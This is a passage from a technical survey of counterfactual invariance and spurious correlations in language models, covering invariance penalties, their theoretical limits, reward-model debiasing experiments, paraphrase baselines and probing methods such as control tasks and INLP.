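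For anti-causal tasks, the invariant predictor with the lowest average error in training is also the best invariant predictor in every causally compatible domain. These domains share the same proportions of labels and the same distribution of X_Y given each label, so any predictor that uses only X_Y has the same error in all of them. In the numerical example, if Y and Z came to agree in 80 per cent of cases, the invariant predictor would still be right 90 per cent of the time, while the accuracy of a predictor that always guesses the opposite of Z would fall from 70 to 20 per cent.

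For causal tasks, the association must also be purely spurious, and there must not be both confounding and selection. If there is confounding, X_Y and the confounder U must make separate contributions to the label:

Y := g(X_Y) + g̃(U) + noise.

If detail instead made book reviews more helpful and clothing reviews less helpful, its average effect would depend on the share of book reviews. Training data from one domain then could not show how useful detail would be in another.

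None of this makes an invariant predictor the best predictor overall. If enthusiastic reviewers write more detailed reviews and readers value the detail in every domain, a predictor that uses this detail may do better everywhere. An invariant predictor cannot use it, because sentiment affects it. Veitch and colleagues therefore also asked when the best invariant predictor has the lowest possible error in the worst compatible domain. They proved that it does if three further conditions hold:

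- the association is purely spurious
- X_YZ gives no information about Y beyond what X_Y and Z give
- every value of Z occurs with at least two different labels.

### Altered words and swapped adjectives

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory by training BERT on several text datasets with each penalty at different strengths. One experiment used Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, with the review score as Y. They assigned each review a random Z of 0 or 1 and altered the words "the" and "a" to match, for example by changing "the" to "thexxxxx" when Z was 1. They chose the training reviews so that Y and Z were equal in 30 per cent of them. Because the score causes the text, the conditional penalty is the appropriate one under the theory.

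They had created the spurious feature themselves, so they could produce the exact counterfactual of every review. With the conditional penalty, switching Z flipped the predicted label in as few as 1.4 per cent of reviews, and accuracy hardly changed. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8 per cent. A very strong marginal penalty also made predictions stable, but it greatly reduced accuracy.

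Another experiment tested natural sentiment, which is harder to manipulate. Z was whether the reviewer gave a high or low star rating, as a stand-in for sentiment. The causal task was to predict whether readers found the review helpful. The anti-causal task was to predict whether the product had the category tag "Clothing", which boots, for example, usually lack. To create counterfactuals, the team replaced positive adjectives with random negative ones and vice versa.

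On both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to these swaps. The marginal penalty made the category classifier more sensitive, perhaps because it used sentiment to compensate for unequal output rates, as in the numerical example. The differences on this task were small, and swaps changed the predicted probabilities by roughly 0.03 to 0.04 on average, compared with up to about 0.1 on the helpfulness task. The swaps also test only part of what a change of sentiment would do, because a disappointed customer's review would differ in more than its adjectives.

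The team then varied how often sentiment agreed with the label in the test data, from 20 to 80 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent in training. Classifiers trained without a penalty became much less accurate as this share rose, and on the helpfulness task they did worse than chance at 80 per cent. Classifiers trained with the matching penalty did better in the changed domains but somewhat worse in the original one, where they could no longer use the association between sentiment and the label.

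### Negation in sentence pairs

The last experiment used MNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. Its sentence pairs are much more likely to be contradictions if the second sentence contains a negation word such as "not". Workers wrote a sentence to match a label they were given, so the task is anti-causal. Veitch and colleagues defined Z as the presence of a negation word and measured accuracy separately for each combination of label and Z.

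The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy in the worst of these groups and reduced overall accuracy only slightly. The marginal penalty did not improve on ordinary training. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the classifier gave the same answer to every pair, and its accuracy in the worst group fell to zero.

A good classifier probably should not be invariant to negation. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish irrelevant features, such as a director's name in a film review, from features that a model needs but should not rely on alone. Their example of the second kind is the word "not" in a pair of sentences, where the first says that a sum grows over time and the second denies that it will grow. Without "not", nobody could tell that the sentences contradict each other.

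Veitch and colleagues treat the word "not" as a proxy for the writer's intention to use negation, but changing that intention would often change the correct label too. The conditional signature is less strict than invariance here. A classifier that is always right satisfies it even if it has to read "not" to find the answer, because its output depends only on Y. Better worst-group accuracy is therefore good evidence that the classifier relies less on a shortcut, but weak evidence of counterfactual invariance.

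### Later tests of the penalties

In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind again used altered words, but with helpfulness as the label, which makes the task causal. They found that medium to strong marginal penalties made accuracy almost the same at every strength of association, as the theory predicts.

They also studied a simpler method, which discards or reweights examples until Y and Z are independent. On an anti-causal task with handwritten digits, this balancing raised accuracy from 71.7 to 88.0 per cent on data without the spurious association. On the helpfulness task, it raised accuracy in the worst group from 9 to 40 per cent, but overall accuracy was only 58 per cent.

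Combining balancing with the marginal penalty can make predictors worse on causal tasks. Balancing selects examples according to Y, a common effect of X_Y and the confounder, which makes X_Y depend on Z. The penalty then removes useful information from the predictor. In the experiment, accuracy was lower after balancing and, at medium penalty strengths, varied more between domains.

Real tasks often have several spurious attributes. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) proves that no single independence condition suits every relation between an attribute and the label. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma therefore choose a condition for each attribute and apply it to the representation h. If h is independent of an attribute Z, so is the output of any classifier that uses only h.

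On digits that varied in both colour and rotation, their method reached 54.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 39.6 per cent for IRM and 32.2 per cent for a conditional MMD method. The older methods applied their conditions to the environment rather than to colour or rotation, so the extra attribute labels may explain part of the gain.

Results on realistic text have been weaker. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* includes three datasets that combine texts from two sources, such as clinical notes from different hospitals, with the source as Z. The positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other in the training data, and this imbalance was reversed in the test data. Worst-group accuracy averaged 57 per cent with ordinary training, 58 per cent with an MMD penalty and 65 per cent after discarding examples to balance the data. The MMD penalty matches the overall distributions, although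 the toolkit's theory calls for independence given Y, so the result is not a direct test of the conditional penalty. But an adversarial method designed to produce independence given Y reached only 56 per cent.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) also applies the idea to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It uses the marginal penalty to make the scores independent of features such as answer length. Length has too many values to compare every pair of them, so the method first sorts answers into a few length ranges.

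### Choosing the attribute and the causal graph

All these methods require someone to decide what should count as Z, which correlations cannot determine. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022), a coauthor of the 2021 paper, gives an example in which reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive review, although replacing it would not change the sentiment. Conversely, if "isn't" appears in half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, the word alone does not help predict the label, yet removing it from "the pizza isn't great" reverses the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that identifying harmful correlations requires knowledge of the subject.

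The direction of causation can also be unclear. The label causes the text if a writer chooses words to express a label they have in mind, but the text causes the label if an annotator later reads the text and assigns one. The same review could therefore call for the conditional penalty if Y is the author's own rating, and for the marginal penalty if Y is an annotator's rating and there is confounding. Kaur and colleagues can infer the type of relation from data only in special cases.

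Veitch and colleagues name the narrow range of causal structures as the main limitation of their work. They assume that X_Y and Z have no common cause. But buyers of expensive shoes might be happier with them and also write more about the leather. Sentiment would not affect the choice of topic, so an invariant predictor could use the topic, but the two would still be correlated in the data. The marginal penalty would then discourage the predictor from using the topic and remove more information than invariance requires. They also say it is not obvious how to extend the method to more complicated tasks such as question answering.

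## 2021–2026: Limits of the criterion, other criteria, and open-ended text

A classifier can satisfy an observable signature and still change its output every time the attribute changes. Suppose half of all restaurant reviewers use the word "spicy" in every review of Mexican food and never for Indian food, the other half do the reverse, and both groups review both cuisines equally often. A classifier that outputs 1 whenever a review contains "spicy" does so for half of the reviews of each cuisine, so its output is independent of the cuisine Z. But if any of these reviewers had eaten at the other kind of restaurant, the word would have appeared or disappeared, and the output would have flipped.

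This is a version of an example in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023), where a fair coin decides whether a variable copies Z or reverses it. With a binary attribute Z and a binary output, there are four kinds of case: the output is always 0, is always 1, copies Z or reverses Z. Only the first two are invariant. If the classifier outputs 1 with the same frequency q for both values of Z, copying and reversing must be equally common, but the data do not determine how common. The share of cases whose output would flip if Z changed can be anything from zero to twice the smaller of q and 1 − q.

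When q is one half, the same data therefore fit both a classifier whose output never flips and one whose output always flips. If one output is rare, the range of possible flip rates is narrower, but that may not help the people affected. Suppose a filter flags 1 per cent of comments from each of two groups. Its decision would flip for at most 2 per cent of all comments, but every flagged comment might have passed if its author had belonged to the other group.

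Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions bounds how often a binary output flips. They also show that invariant models have measure zero among the discrete causal models that satisfy the conditions, so a model picked at random would almost never be invariant. In the example, invariance requires the share of copying cases to be exactly zero.

Anthis and Veitch could equate counterfactual fairness with demographic parity in some settings because they ruled out causal effects that cancel exactly, like those in the copying and reversing cases here. Their assumption is easier to accept for a natural process than for a trained predictor, which can lower an independence penalty by making effects cancel. The predictor in the previous section did this by using Z to even out its output rates.

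There may also be few invariant predictors. For discrete variables, Fawkes and Evans prove that in almost all causal models the only counterfactually invariant functions are those of variables that Z does not affect. Exceptions require a precise relationship between the variables. For example, if X := 2Z + U, where Z and U are each 0 or 1, then Z affects X but not whether X is odd or even, so a predictor that uses only the parity of X is invariant. It stops being invariant if Z also changes U, if only in a few cases.

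If Z affects every input variable, the only invariant functions are almost always constant. How much this matters for text depends on what Z is. If Z is cuisine, changing it might leave a sentence about parking untouched, and an invariant predictor could use that sentence. But many fairness researchers argue that attributes such as race affect almost everything recorded about a person. If so, an exactly invariant predictor will rarely be useful.

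### Kernel methods and a weaker definition

Independence can guarantee a weaker property. Quinzan and colleagues, in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* (2022), require only that the distribution of predictions stay the same when Z changes, among cases that share some observed characteristics W. In a slightly modified form that Fawkes and Evans use, the requirement is

P(f(X(z)) = y | W = w, Z = z) = P(f(X(z′)) = y | W = w, Z = z).

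The "spicy" classifier meets this requirement if W is empty, since half of its outputs are 1 both before and after the change. The requirement is as strict as invariance for each case if W includes the output itself or the whole input.

Quinzan and colleagues train such predictors using a kernel measure of dependence, which compares real pairs of an output and its Z with artificial pairs whose two parts come from different examples. Two pairs count as similar if both their outputs and their values of Z are similar. With a suitable similarity function, the distance between the two sets of pairs is zero only if the output and Z are independent. This measure suits a continuous Z, such as a person's age, better than the penalties of Veitch and colleagues, which compare the outputs for one value of Z with those for another.

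They use the Hilbert–Schmidt conditional independence criterion, which makes this comparison at each value of a set of variables S. The causal graph determines S, which must block every non-causal path from Z to the output without including anything affected by a variable on a causal path. Fawkes and Evans show that the same rule yields the signatures of Veitch and colleagues, and that Z need not be discrete. Kernel methods therefore make the penalty easier to apply, but a predictor that incurs zero penalty may still change its prediction in individual cases when Z changes.

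### Features that cause the label

A predictor that always gives the same answer is perfectly invariant, so invariance cannot be the only aim. Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, start instead from what the label responds to. Let h be a feature that is present (1) or absent (0) in an image, and let Y(h = 1) be the label the image would have had with the feature present. They use three probabilities that Pearl had defined for causes in general:

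- sufficiency: P(Y(h = 1) = 1 | h = 0, Y = 0)
- necessity: P(Y(h = 0) = 0 | h = 1, Y = 1)
- necessity and sufficiency: P(Y(h = 1) = 1 and Y(h = 0) = 0).

They call a representation non-spurious if its probability of sufficiency is high. Adding a dog's face to an image without a dog would make people label it "dog", but adding grass would not, however often dogs and grass appear together. They call a representation efficient if its probability of necessity is high. The combined feature "dog's face and four legs" is inefficient, because removing one leg switches the feature off without changing the label.

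All three quantities involve labels that nobody has observed, but average effects limit the combined probability:

P(Y(h = 1) = 1 and Y(h = 0) = 0) ≥ P(Y = 1 | do(h = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(h = 0)).

If 90 per cent of images would be labelled "dog" with the feature switched on and 20 per cent with it switched off, the label must depend on the feature in at least 70 per cent of images. A difference in averages therefore sets a minimum on the share of individual labels that change with the feature. But the averages can be equal even when every label changes, as the "spicy" classifier shows.

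Estimating the two averages requires correcting for whatever makes features occur together, such as the overall design of a photograph. Wang and Jordan infer this common cause C from the pixels with a statistical model, estimate how the label depends on h among images with similar values of C, and then average over C. Their learning method, CAUSAL-REP, searches for a representation in which each dimension has a high lower bound when the other dimensions are held fixed. A dimension that nearly duplicates another gets a low bound because it adds little.

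The method works with a single dataset and does not need anyone to name a spurious attribute. But it requires that the pixels reveal C almost exactly and that the chosen inputs can take any of their values whatever C is. Neighbouring pixels often break the second condition, because data in which two pixels always match can't show how the label would respond if they differed. Wang and Jordan therefore restrict the method to representations that depend on a small set of inputs. They also assume that annotators label the finished image by looking at it, which rules out cases like a film review labelled with its author's own rating.

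### When an irrelevant attribute is useful

An attribute that does not predict the label can still help a predictor interpret other features. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of cow and penguin photographs, half of each taken by day and half at night. Suppose the animal's visible outline identifies it correctly 90 per cent of the time by day but only 60 per cent at night. A predictor that follows the outline is right in 75 per cent of cases, and if it also uses the brightness, it can assign higher confidence to its daytime predictions.

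Suppose we now require the representation to have the same distribution by day and by night for each kind of animal. Any predictor based on it must then be equally accurate in both conditions. Since no predictor can exceed 60 per cent accuracy at night, this one can't exceed 60 per cent by day either, so requiring full independence in this example discards most of the information available in daylight.

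Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, propose a less restrictive condition. They consider domains that differ only in how the attribute, which they call a nuisance, is related to the label. They require Y to be independent of Z given h in a reference distribution where Z and Y are independent. In the example, the outline alone fails because an outline seen in the dark is weaker evidence, but the outline and brightness together pass because the brightness already reveals whether it is night.

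They prove that any representation that passes does at least as well in every such domain as ignoring the input. If knowing one passing representation means the others add no information about the label, that representation is the best of them in every domain. They also prove that in some families of domains, the best representation that passes outperforms every fully independent one.

Their method, nuisance-randomized distillation (NuRD), first makes Z and Y independent in the training data. It can do this by weighting each example by P(Y)/P(Y | Z). If 90 per cent of grass backgrounds show cows and both animals are equally common, a cow on grass gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a penguin on grass gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Weighting is not enough when features mix the label and the nuisance, as in X₁ = Y − Z + noise and X₂ = Y + Z + noise, so NuRD also learns a representation with a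 penalty on dependence. X₁ + X₂ would be a good representation here because Z cancels out.

Puli and colleagues tested NuRD on photographs of birds. In the training data, 90 per cent of waterbirds appeared over water and 90 per cent of landbirds over land, and the test data reversed these proportions. Ordinary training reached 66 per cent accuracy and NuRD 83 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for a model trained on data without the correlation. In another experiment, most training X-rays with pneumonia came from one collection and most healthy ones from another, and the test data reversed this. Ordinary training scored 37 per cent, worse than guessing, and NuRD 61 per cent. In both experiments the nuisance was the border of the image, which has far too many values for a comparison of groups.

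These experiments do not test the less restrictive condition, though. Training under it alone tended to get stuck on representations of the nuisance that did not help predict the label, so they instead required Z to be independent of Y and h jointly, which is the full independence they argue against in their theory. The gains come from randomizing and removing the nuisance, while the advantage of keeping part of it has been shown only in theory.

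### Free-text answers

A chatbot that answers a man and a woman in different words may be giving both the same advice, so requiring identical outputs would be too strict. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, restate the criterion for what they call task-relevant behaviour. Let x and x′ be two prompts that differ only in a demographic expression, R a response, and B(R) its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. They require

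P(B(R) = b | x) ≈ P(B(R) = b | x′) for every behaviour b.

The criterion compares distributions because a chatbot's answers to the same prompt vary. No general formula for B exists, so training uses a reward model's scores instead.

Ordinary training with a reward model does not enforce the criterion, because it never compares the responses to x with the responses to x′. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. Adding a constant to all scores for one prompt changes none of these comparisons, so scores for different prompts need not be comparable. The chatbot then learns through GRPO, a method in which it writes 16 responses to each prompt and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

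To see whether this matters, Demir and colleagues took responses that mention no demographic terms and scored each one under both prompts of a pair. The reward model they used, from the Skywork series, gave the same response 0.243 points more on average when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a black person, and 0.236 more for a man than for a woman. The gap also depended on which prompt had produced the response:

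| Source of the response | Average advantage under the white or male prompt |
|---|---|
| White prompt | 0.331 |
| Black prompt | 0.153 |
| Male prompt | 0.379 |
| Female prompt | 0.088 |

Each row combines a constant preference of about 0.24 with a bonus for responses scored under the prompt that produced them. The bonus is about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. GRPO cancels the constant preference, because that raises all 16 scores equally, but not the bonus, so the chatbot learns to tailor its answers to the group. As in the "spicy" problem, the bonus alone could give both groups the same average score even though moving any one response to the other prompt would lower its score.

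One remedy is to change the reward model, as *Beyond Reward Hacking* does with its independence penalty. This can reduce the incentive to tailor answers, but independence does not guarantee invariance. Demir and colleagues leave the reward model as it is and change how the chatbot learns from it.

### Four ways to train on pairs of prompts

They compared four training objectives, each of which adds some link between the two prompts in a pair:

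- *Response Matching* penalises differences between the chatbot's next-token probabilities under the two prompts.
- *Reward Symmetrization* scores a response under its own prompt, scores a version with the demographic words swapped under the other prompt, and averages the two.
- *Reward Expectation Matching* penalises the squared difference between the average rewards for the two prompts.
- *Transformed Reward Expectation Matching* makes the comparison within one prompt. It compares the average score of the responses written for that prompt with that of the other prompt's responses after swapping the demographic words, and then does the same for the other prompt.

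Response Matching penalises even a harmless change of pronoun. Reward Symmetrization does not penalise unequal scores, so a response with scores of 10 and 2 ranks above one with scores of 5 and 5. Reward Expectation Matching can penalise a difference in scale as if it were a difference in quality. Suppose a chatbot gives men and women identical answers, but the reward model adds 0.24 to every score for men. The objective would push the chatbot to give men worse answers and women better ones. The transformed version of this objective compares both sets of answers under the woman's prompt and then under the man's, so the 0.24 cancels out.

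Equal average rewards are still a weaker requirement than equal behaviour. A chatbot that recommended one kind of mortgage to women and another to men would satisfy both versions of Reward Expectation Matching if the reward model scored both answers equally.

The team built a set of 2,582 prompt pairs, 1,636 about race and 946 about gender, from public collections of questions. One language model wrote the pairs and another labelled them using a policy developed with domain experts. In 1,737 pairs, both prompts should receive the same answer, as when a black or a white user asks for cooking instructions. In 379 pairs, the answers should differ, as when someone asks for notable female or male filmmakers. In the other 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, the answers may be the same or different.

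The researchers first trained a small model with 4 billion parameters on 10,000 conversations that mentioned no people, then for 1,000 steps on pairs that call for the same answer. Three other language models judged the results on substance, assumed capability, tone and unrequested comments about the person's group.

Ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful but gave it the lowest scores on all four criteria. All the new objectives reached a similar reward on prompts without demographic information, and Transformed Reward Expectation Matching received the highest scores from the judges. For one pair of prompts, about helping a white or a black grandmother find a Medicare plan, its answers scored 95 out of 100, compared with 47 for ordinary GRPO. In response to the prompt about the black grandmother, the ordinary GRPO model told the user to search for "Black Medicare navigator" programmes.

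None of the objectives kept the model as even-handed as it was before reward training. Before that training, the reward model scored responses written for a group about the same as swapped responses written for the other group. After training with the transformed objective, it scored a group's own responses 0.41 to 0.97 points higher, and the gap was larger after ordinary GRPO. The judges' scores are also noisy, with agreement beyond chance of only 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect, partly because most ratings were near the top. Each judge saw one answer at a time and had to imagine the other version of the prompt.

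Multiple-choice tests did not detect much of the problem. Response Matching did well on them but poorly in free text, where its answers started out similar and then diverged. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, even ordinary GRPO appeared unbiased. With Reward Symmetrization, a man who asked about mortgages got a neutral comparison, while a woman who asked the same question was told that fixed rates were "a safer choice" for women because of lower incomes and career breaks.

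### When the answer should differ

A model trained to ignore gender everywhere would serve a user poorly who asks for female filmmakers. Demir and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they also trained the model on pairs that call for different answers and on prompts without demographic information. They applied their objectives only to pairs that call for the same answer. On the pairs that call for different answers, the judges' scores fell during ordinary GRPO but stayed close to their starting level with Reward Symmetrization and the transformed objective. The models continued to use demographic information where it was relevant.

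The transformed objective helped in free text, but its multiple-choice results were less favourable. On questions where the correct answer depends on a legal or factual difference between groups, it did worse than ordinary GRPO because it made the model somewhat too reluctant to distinguish between groups. On DiscrimEval, which consists of yes-or-no decisions about people who differ only in demographic details, the gap between groups grew to the same size under all three methods.

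Someone also has to decide which class each pair belongs to. The team calls its labels "contestable normative claims" and plans to release the prompts without the judging instructions or the division into training and test sets. Veitch and colleagues left the choice of Z to the user, and with open-ended requests someone has to make that choice again for each prompt.

### Compared with a paraphrase

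All these tests treat a change in output as a response to the edited attribute. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) object that an edit also changes the wording, and language models are sensitive to wording. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 per cent of the time. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1 per cent of the time, a statistically indistinguishable rate.

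In causal terms, swapping "he" for "she" is a compound treatment because it changes the wording as well as the gender. Yang and colleagues propose comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens. The match matters because larger paraphrases have larger effects. On one question, whether a patient could manage at home, the share of answers that flipped rose from 6 to 14 per cent as the paraphrased share of the text rose from 5 to 60 per cent.

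They applied this baseline to MedPerturb, which had reported that language models' treatment decisions were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for the smaller of two models and all for edits that added colourful language. None of the gender edits had a detectable effect beyond that of a paraphrase.

The comparison can detect strong effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping gender flipped 87 per cent of the smaller model's answers. The comparison also detected a bias in a task of deciding whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The model's log-odds usually varied by 15 to 20, so this shift rarely changed the answer, and the share of flipped answers exceeded the paraphrase baseline by only 0.7 percentage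 points.

The direction of the changes adds information to a count of flips, because a biased model moves answers consistently against one group, while a paraphrase may move them either way. However, a model can violate counterfactual invariance without a consistent direction. If it changes a diagnosis when the patient's gender changes, it has failed the criterion for that patient, even if a paraphrase would also have changed the diagnosis. Developers need the paraphrase baseline to tell whether gender is responsible, because training against gender bias will not fix a general sensitivity to wording.

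A result no larger than the baseline is also weak evidence that an attribute has no effect. The MedPerturb experiments used only 100 patient descriptions, and a paraphrase can slightly change the meaning of a medical text, which inflates the baseline.

The objection applies to the DiscrimEval results above. Yang and colleagues found demographic differences of up to 1.0 in log-odds on that benchmark, but none of 14 comparisons was significantly larger than the effect of a matched paraphrase. They used other models, so this does not overturn the finding that reward training widens the gap. But Demir and colleagues did not include a paraphrase baseline, so some of the increase could come from the model becoming more sensitive to wording in general.

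### Finding shortcuts automatically

Tests like these start from an attribute that someone already suspects a model uses. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for candidate attributes, then uses edits to check whether a model relies on them. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. One program might check whether the second sentence contains "never". UNMASK keeps the patterns associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.

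UNMASK tests whether a trained classifier uses a pattern that is associated with a label, since the association in the data doesn't prove that it does. It first checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but that label is wrong. It then has a language model rewrite examples to remove the pattern and keep the meaning. The pattern's program confirms the removal, and another language model checks the meaning. If the probability of the associated label falls by enough on average, UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut that the classifier uses.

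On natural language inference, the search produced ten patterns, including negation words and overlap between the two sentences. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them, but RoBERTa on only six. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of its label by about ten, yet the edits did not confirm that either model relied on it. Correlations in the training data would have suggested the same shortcuts for both models.

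For film reviews, the edits confirmed none of the patterns common enough to test (five in one dataset and eight in another). Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since words that express sentiment are not spurious in a sentiment task. An edit that removes "wonderful" but keeps the review positive will usually replace it with another positive expression, which BERT can use instead, so the result does not show that BERT ignores such words.

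The confirmed patterns can also replace hand-made labels in training. On a dataset of online comments, UNMASK found patterns that covered six of eight demographic identities without any identity labels. Retraining BERT's last layer on data balanced by these patterns raised accuracy in the worst group from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent. An earlier study that used hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1 per cent.

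Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on data for evaluating reward models. In the safety portion, apologetic refusals perfectly predicted one side of the comparison. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model with edits, so this pattern in the data is not yet evidence that a reward model uses a shortcut.

UNMASK can find only patterns that fit in a short program, which excludes topic and style. The objection from Yang and colleagues also applies to its edits. The direction of the change offers some protection, because random sensitivity to wording should not consistently lower the probability of one label. However, rewriting can remove other clues along with the pattern. When a text contains several patterns, UNMASK usually removes them together, so the measured drop may overstate the effect of each one.

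## 2017–2021: From reading a property in a representation to changing it

Editing an input can show that a model's output depends on an attribute, but not where the model represents that attribute. Researchers had been using probes to study this for several years before anyone defined counterfactual invariance. In 2017 Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues probed translation models for part of speech and word forms, and later probes recovered syntax and aspects of meaning from models such as BERT. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, which measure temperature without producing the heat. Many researchers took high probe accuracy as evidence that a model had learned grammar just by predicting words.

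A probe learns from labelled examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that if a representation preserves the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. The vector for "dog" might only identify the word, and the probe could learn from its labels that "dog" is a noun. Even if the vector does encode the property being probed, the model may not use that information to produce its output.

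### Words with random labels

Hewitt and Liang used control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, keeping each tag about as common as in real text. "Dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence, and "run" as a number. No language model could have learned these tags from its training text, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. If a probe does this well, its score on the real tags may also come from memorisation.

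They tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018 that preceded BERT. One kind of probe was linear and the other was a small neural network with a single hidden layer. These are the accuracies, in per cent, on ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
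| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network did barely better than the linear probe on real tags, but it could memorise nearly all the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on real tags and its accuracy on random tags selectivity, and they recommend probes with high selectivity. (In later work on interventions, the same word means how little an intervention changes properties it does not target.) The large network also relied on a spurious feature. It often labelled singular names such as the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural, probably because they end in "s". The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

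The control task also cast doubt on comparisons between layers. Probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, at 97.2 against 96.6 per cent for a linear probe. But the gap between part-of-speech accuracy and control-task accuracy was larger for the second layer, at 31.4 points. The first layer's higher accuracy may come from words being easier to identify there, closer to the input, rather than from a better representation of parts of speech.

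Random tags are an imperfect comparison, though. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in a control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise each word's tag, which would fail for many words in real text. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels, so that whatever a probe has to memorise adds to the total.

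*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. Its method, which prompts the language model for the tags, scored 74.5 per cent on random tags and 19.8 points higher on real ones. That gap, which is Hewitt and Liang's measure of selectivity, was the smallest of any method in the comparison, although other tests had indicated that the method was the most selective.

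Researchers still use control tasks, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, presents as a baseline for probe accuracy. Researchers can also adapt the control to a shortcut they suspect the probe is using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a representation from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Representations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among representations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

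### A causal model of the training data

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, separate the two contributions more rigorously, but only where they know exactly how the training text was generated. They trained a 350-million-parameter language model on a million examples from a small programming language. Each example contained a starting grid, a final grid and a program of six to ten actions that moved a robot from one to the other. The grids in between never appeared in the text. They then trained probes to predict, after each action, the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock.

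The rules of the programming language affect the probe's accuracy through the language model's training text, the probe's training labels, and the probe's test labels. Only the first concerns what the language model learned. One could isolate its effect by training a second language model on text that follows different rules and measuring how much worse the probe does, but this would be far too expensive for a large model.

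Jin and Rinard keep the language model and change the probe's labels instead. Under their alternative rules M′, the instruction to turn right makes the robot turn left, the instruction to turn left moves it forward, and the instruction to move turns it right. Let A(M, M′) be the accuracy when the language model has learned from rules M and the probe is trained and tested on rules M′. They compute

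A(M, M) − A(M, M′).

Retraining the language model would give A(M, M) − A(M′, M) instead. M′ only reassigns the same three effects to different instructions, so both sets of rules are equally hard to learn and A(M, M′) equals A(M′, M). The comparison without retraining therefore gives the same answer. More generally, a positive difference proves that the language model contributed if A(M′, M′) ≥ A(M, M) and A(M, M′) ≥ A(M′, M).

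The difference was positive for every probe they trained, so the model had learned something about grids it never saw. Ranking the steps by this difference also reversed their ranking by accuracy. Programs in the training text could end after six to ten actions, and at these steps probes with one and two hidden layers were about 48 and 51 per cent accurate, compared with about 52 and 58 per cent at earlier and later steps. But the language model contributed about 12 and 15 points at steps six to ten, and only 4 and 7 points at the other steps.

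The difference depends on the choice of alternative rules. When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right, it was close to zero, because the robot usually followed a mirror image of its original path and the two sets of labels were very similar. They therefore treat a positive difference as evidence that the model has learned a property, but they don't treat a zero difference as evidence that it hasn't. The method is also hard to apply to natural language, because a researcher studying parts of speech, for example, would have to know what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

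### Encoded but not needed

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether models encode properties that they do not need. They trained models on versions of a task that required a given property, such as verb tense or subject number, and on versions that did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases.

Even a better probe cannot show whether a model uses a property, because it examines only the representation. Researchers therefore began to change representations and observe the effect on the output, an approach now called causal probing. If a model relies on grammatical number to predict a verb's form, changing the number encoded in its representation should change the form it predicts.

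### Removing a property: INLP

One way to change a property is to erase it, but after a researcher subtracts one probe's direction, a new probe can often find the property along another. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the step. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Subtract from each representation its projection onto the probe's direction.
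3. Train a new probe on the results, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common value.

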